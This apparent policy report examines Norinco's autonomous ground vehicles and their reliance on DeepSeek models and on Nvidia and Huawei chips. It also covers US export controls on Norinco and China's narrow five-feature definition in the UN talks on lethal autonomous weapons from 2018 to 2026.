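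Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, and Cheung and Lau suggest that state-owned companies adapt more slowly to new technology. The P60 fits this pattern, since a private firm supplied the software and Norinco supplied the vehicle. Similarly, McFaul and colleagues found that a large share of AI contracts went to nontraditional vendors.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The comparison is also hard to believe, because 48 hours would give the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. At the system's claimed rate of over 200 scenarios a second, a conventional simulation probably did most of the computation, and the language model set it up or summarised the results.

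### Nvidia and Huawei chips

AI developers need powerful chips to train a model but can run it on much weaker ones, particularly if it is small. The evidence about American chips in Chinese military research mostly concerns training and laboratory work. Reuters searched two years of patent filings and found 35 applications that referred to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that the US government barred from export to China in September 2022. The applications came from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and the Seven Sons universities. The same institutions filed 15 patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips.

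None of the 35 came from Norinco. The patents also don't prove smuggling, because they don't record when the chips reached China, and an institute that bought A100s legally in 2021 could still be using them. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the company cannot track individual resales, that small quantities of old second-hand chips don't enable anything new, and that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military.

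McFaul and Bresnick offer evidence against the last point. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s, a more powerful Nvidia chip under the same export ban, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is based on Meta's Llama, so the laboratory probably wanted American chips to run a modified American model. In July 2024 a PLA unit requested supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. However, they note that many tenders require domestic technology, and they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

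A P60 would need no restricted American chips on board. Landship planned to use Huawei's vehicle computer, Huawei's 310P chip and, according to Asia Times, the RK3588 from the Chinese firm Rockchip, which hobbyists can buy on a small circuit board. In August 2022, a few weeks before Washington restricted the A100, IDriverPlus signed an agreement with Huawei to develop self-driving systems on Ascend chips. American chips matter to the P60 mainly through DeepSeek, which trained R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, according to Asia Times.

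### What the United States forbids

The US government has restricted Norinco for more than thirty years, at first over rifles and missiles. In May 1994 the Clinton administration banned imports of most Chinese guns and ammunition, which closed a large civilian market to Norinco Corporation, the trading company. In 1996 undercover federal agents in California received about 2,000 smuggled automatic rifles, and prosecutors charged representatives of Norinco Corporation and another state-owned exporter, Poly Technologies. In May 2003 the State Department penalised Norinco Corporation for assisting Iran's ballistic missile programme. The department barred the company's products from the United States for two years and stopped federal agencies from buying from it.

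Later measures concern investment. Executive Order 13959, which President Trump signed in November 2020, barred Americans from buying publicly traded securities of companies that the Pentagon had identified as Chinese military companies, including Norinco. In June 2021, President Biden replaced this with Executive Order 14032 and a list, maintained by the Treasury, that named Norinco and its publicly traded tank maker, Inner Mongolia First Machinery. The order bars Americans from trading the listed companies' shares or bonds, but not from selling those companies goods.

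The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act. Norinco was on the first edition, in June 2021, and as a state-owned tank maker it is unlikely to have been removed. *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the June 2026 edition has 188 entries, among them Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and the drone maker DJI. *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon may not contract directly with listed firms from 30 June 2026. Norinco loses little from this ban because it had no prospect of selling tanks to the US Army.

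Only export controls directly restrict what Norinco can obtain. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send specified US goods or technology without a licence. Because it covers organisations by name, it works better against a single company than against a conglomerate with dozens of institutes. An entry for a fire-control institute, for instance, wouldn't cover a tank factory in another city.

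In September 2025 the department's export-control office tried to change this with its Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically extends restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If Norinco's parent company were on the Entity List, every factory and institute it majority-owned would be covered. The rule does not extend restrictions from a listed subsidiary to its parent.

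The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, according to the law firm Fenwick, the restrictions apply only to the entities and addresses on the Entity List. In December 2026, therefore, a Norinco subsidiary is not subject to Entity List restrictions if neither its name nor its address is on the list. Other export rules still apply to it, including one that requires a licence to send certain goods to any military end user in China, listed or not.

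### How far the restrictions reach the AI

Norinco can put DeepSeek in a vehicle without buying AI from an American company or anyone else, because an engineer can download the model in an afternoon. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that is true, Norinco can download the model for the P60 without anyone's agreement. A US listing of Norinco cannot stop it from downloading the model from a Chinese website.

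Restrictions on Norinco are just as hard to extend to Landship, the integrator. Even if the Affiliates Rule were fully in force, it would apply only through ownership, and Landship's known connection with Norinco is commercial. The Commerce Department would have to name Landship or IDriverPlus to restrict them through the Entity List. Neither Reuters nor Asia Times mentions a US listing of either firm, which is weak evidence that there was none in 2025. Listing them could make it harder for them to get American chips and development software, but they would keep the driving software they already have, and Huawei could still supply a computer.

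Chip controls could have more effect because they restrict the laboratories that train the models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA relies on commercial models, so slowing DeepSeek and its competitors will also slow the PLA. This is persuasive for work that depends on the best available model, such as cyber operations or analysing large amounts of intelligence, but less so for a supply vehicle. A small model from early 2025 may already be good enough to turn a sergeant's instruction into a route, and later controls cannot remove a model that has already been released.

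The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Whether a particular buyer is on a restricted list matters little when the government refuses a chip to everyone in China, but once some buyers can get licences, officials have to decide which ones are civilian. A firm like IDriverPlus is a difficult case because it makes self-driving products for civilian customers and also has a partnership with an arms maker.

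The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces further controls, this time on the use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and could make the next Chinese model slower or more expensive to train. That would affect Norinco only later, by leaving it a weaker model to download.

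Restrictions on suppliers may have the most effect by threatening their other business. When the Pentagon listed Alibaba, the company denied military ties and threatened legal action, although the listing stopped only defence contracts. The prospect of a listing might make a company with foreign customers and investors hesitate to put its software in a Norinco vehicle, because it has a reputation to protect. Landship seems unlikely to be deterred, since it publishes a white paper on autonomous weapons that includes a sales contact's telephone number.

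## Sales abroad and the debate over lethal autonomous weapons

On 25 October 2018, Zeng Yi, then a senior Norinco executive, told the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." The forum is China's main conference for foreign defence officials and scholars. Zeng also called the growing military use of AI "inevitable" and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who attended, reported the speech in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

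Allen paraphrases Zeng when giving the date, so it is unclear what Zeng meant by "lethal autonomous weapons" or whether he was talking about China or the whole world. A Chinese transcript might settle this. 环球网's *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势* (2018), a Chinese news report on that day's session about AI and war, quotes an arms control specialist but doesn't mention Zeng. Zeng is easy to confuse with a namesake who works on AI ethics, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whom Xinhua (2025) quotes on AI.

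Allen contrasted the speech with more cautious statements by Chinese officials. Three months earlier, Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, had said that countries should "cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". A scholar at a PLA think tank privately favoured something like arms control for military robots, though he thought it would be unusually hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor. Allen concluded that China's leaders worry about an AI arms race but mostly regard military AI as inevitable and pursue it aggressively. He thought the worry could still be sincere, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

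Zeng's speech supports only part of that conclusion. The Communist Party picks Norinco's chairman, and a senior executive would be unlikely to contradict the party at an official forum. The speech is therefore decent evidence that officials found such a forecast acceptable, but not that the government had decided to build these weapons. Zeng also had a commercial reason to predict demand for what his company hoped to sell. A better guide to policy is a speech given the day before by Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. According to what Allen heard, Ding said China would use "intelligent technology" to catch up with the most advanced militaries, a much weaker claim than Zeng's forecast of a battlefield without people.

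Zeng's forecast for 2025 was wrong about the date. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely rolled out. Activists have good reason to emphasise how far these weapons have spread, so this is fairly strong evidence against the forecast. People are certainly still fighting, as the casualties in Ukraine show. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that drones account for most of a year's casualties there.

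Autonomous weapons existed well before Zeng spoke, however, if the term is defined loosely enough. Since the 1990s, Israel has sold the Harpy, a loitering munition that finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. Much of the diplomacy has therefore been about how to define autonomous weapons.

### China's five features

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In April 2018 China gave the treaty's expert group a position paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes them as follows:

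1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once somebody has activated the device, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities.

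On 13 April, two days after the date on the paper, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new CCW protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the use of these weapons, so states could still develop, build and stockpile them. There is a practical case for starting with use, because inspectors could hardly check what software a laboratory is writing. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. CNAS concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons.

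In a 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and the rest, which they should regulate. It now used the five features to define the unacceptable group. A weapon must have all five at once to fall under the ban, Gerald Mako writes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. China had not changed this threshold by the end of the 2025 expert meetings. Weapons in the regulated group need only "appropriate" human involvement.

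### Three Norinco weapons under the definition

Three Norinco machines serve as examples: the remote-controlled Lynx; the Sharp Claw VU-T2, which, according to its specification, drives itself and points out targets; and the small robot wolf, which carries an explosive charge. The table's entry for the wolf is based on the worst case, in which it chooses its own target after release.

| Feature | Armed Lynx | Sharp Claw VU-T2 | Explosive wolf, worst case |
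|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout the task | No | No, a person fires | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | No, within radio range | Unknown |
| Attacks regardless of target or conditions | No | No | Probably not |
| Learns and expands its abilities | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Banned if all five must hold | No | No | No |

The ban clearly would not cover the Lynx or the VU-T2, because a person fires their weapons. The wolf comes closer to meeting the ban's criteria but also falls outside them. A robot built to track a target is selective by design, even if its software sometimes mistakes a farmer for a soldier, and the Chinese wording describes a device that kills regardless of circumstances, not one that makes mistakes. Nothing published about the wolf suggests that it learns in the field, either. Engineers normally train image-recognition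 software before delivery and leave it unchanged until the next update.

Norinco could also keep a more autonomous wolf outside the ban by adding a stop command. But an enemy might jam the radio, and it is unclear whether a weapon counts as impossible to terminate if its owner can stop it in principle but not in battle.

The test is so demanding that an ordinary buried landmine would escape the ban. A landmine is lethal, acts without human control, usually can't be switched off from a distance, and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, but it lacks the fifth feature, the ability to learn.

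The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses a much wider description, covering a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can still meet that description if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand. The worst-case wolf would meet it, with or without a stop command, while the Lynx would not. The VU-T2 would not meet it as long as it cannot fire without a person, but that depends on software that an outsider can't inspect.

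The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. According to another UN transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that a weapon still fits the description of an autonomous weapon if people specify a class of targets and the weapon selects on its own which objects in that class to attack. A munition set to attack any tank in a valley would therefore count. China did not block the report, so it went along with this broad description for the purpose of discussion, but that doesn't oblige it to support a ban on everything the description covers.

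### A loophole or a first step

Allen called the Chinese definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban based on it would be useless. He also thought it would be unnecessary, because hardly any commander wants a weapon that can't be stopped, kills at random and changes its own behaviour. According to CNAS, the proposal earned China good press for supporting restrictions without limiting its weapons programmes, and was the strongest sign that China's concern about an arms race might be insincere.

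Mako's criticism is more about the weapons the ban would leave out. A weapon could lack one of the five features and still be unable to reliably tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, as the laws of war require. China's "appropriate" human involvement seems to him closer to supervision, where a person watches and can step in, than to approval of each attack. That makes it harder to say who is responsible when a machine attacks the wrong people. Countries are supposed to review the legality of new weapons themselves, but China discloses very little about its reviews. The Lieber Institute article adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

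Part of the defence of China's position is a comparison with those other powers. Jinghan Zeng, a professor who gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee, said China's repeated calls for a ban set it apart from other major players. Campaigners quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) name the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, among the main opponents of negotiations. A narrow ban might also be the only kind that military powers would accept, and states could widen it later.

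The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers some support for this view. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, it welcomes China's initiatives and sees parallels between the two approaches, since both would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But the ICRC wants to ban weapons that target people directly and weapons that behave unpredictably, including those controlled by machine learning. Its ban would cover the explosive wolf if the robot hunted people on its own, while China's would not.

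The two-part structure is therefore useful, but the five features are poor criteria for a ban because they would not remove any known Norinco product from the market. Only the regulations for "acceptable" weapons could restrain those products, and China has not said in any detail what human involvement it would consider appropriate.

### Votes and talks in 2025 and 2026

China has always attached conditions to its support for a treaty. In 2024 it backed a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states had agreed on definitions and scope, and it repeated the point at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. On 6 November that year, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for the elements of an agreement to be completed. According to Mako, 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained.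 Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports more votes in favour in what appears to be the 2026 vote, but it is unclear how China voted that time.

Later in November 2025, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". The CCW includes the main military powers, so a treaty made there would bind them, but each of them can also veto it.

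Russia used that veto at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. On the opening day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and the delegates had to meet informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the delegates weakened the central proposal. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Early the next morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. After Russia objected to that wording, the delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. They will now elaborate an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, but have not settled whether it will be binding.

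China played a smaller part in this than Russia or the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. This category is loose because it also includes European and NATO states, and the same summary says that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. China also gave up nothing by being willing, because Russia's objections meant that China never had to show what it would sign.

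Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, and the US delegation in Geneva said they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

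In Geneva, China describes the weapons it considers acceptable in almost the same words. A robot that chooses its own targets while a soldier watches and can stop it might count as under human control in this sense, although it would be on the fourth level. So the Shenzhen talks, at least as both sides described them, don't require Norinco to change any of its weapons.

States that want a ban could instead write one without the military powers, as they did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this if the CCW stays blocked. China never joined the cluster munitions treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The treaty could still affect Norinco if its customers joined and could no longer buy certain weapons.

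### Exhibitions in the Gulf and few known buyers

A treaty would stop little trade for now. Norinco Corporation has long sold manned weapons abroad, and Thailand, Pakistan and Nigeria all use its VT4 tank, but it has few, if any, documented sales of armed UGVs. No foreign buyer is publicly known for the armed Lynx, the VU-T10 or the VU-T2.

Norinco has looked for customers abroad, showing the P60, the VU-T2 and the mine-clearing model at exhibitions in Abu Dhabi. This indicates that the Chinese authorities are willing to let foreigners see these products, and presumably order them, but it is not evidence that anyone has placed an order.

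The closest documented sale of an armed Chinese machine with advertised autonomy was made by another company, the drone maker Ziyan. It sold its Blowfish A2 to the United Arab Emirates, according to CNAS. The drone weighs 38 kilograms and carries missiles or machine guns. Ziyan's website claimed that it "autonomously performs" missions including precision strikes, but the sale doesn't show how the Emirates use it. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have also bought larger Chinese armed drones, but other companies make those, and people mostly operate them remotely.

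Some sales may have gone unnoticed. SIPRI's arms transfers database, the standard public record, covers major weapons such as tanks, other armoured vehicles and drones above 20 kilograms. A country could buy a few robot wolves or light unarmoured UGVs without appearing in it. A fleet of VU-T10s would be harder to hide, so the lack of a known buyer is stronger evidence that the heavy vehicles haven't been sold abroad than that the small ones haven't. Customers would have reason to hesitate over either, since the machines are new and it is still unclear which of them the PLA has bought.

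Chinese law would treat an autonomous weapon like any other arms export. Only state-authorised companies may export arms, and the government must approve their contracts. Under the arms export regulations, a sale should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence and should not harm regional or world peace or interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also requires documents on who will use the goods and for what purpose, and the user must promise not to pass the goods on without permission.

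These rules concern the buyer and the purpose of the sale, not how autonomous the weapon is. Jinghan Zeng told the British committee that he knew of no Chinese law or regulation specifically on autonomous weapons. The ban that China proposed in 2018 covered only use, so Norinco could still have built and sold even a weapon with all five features.
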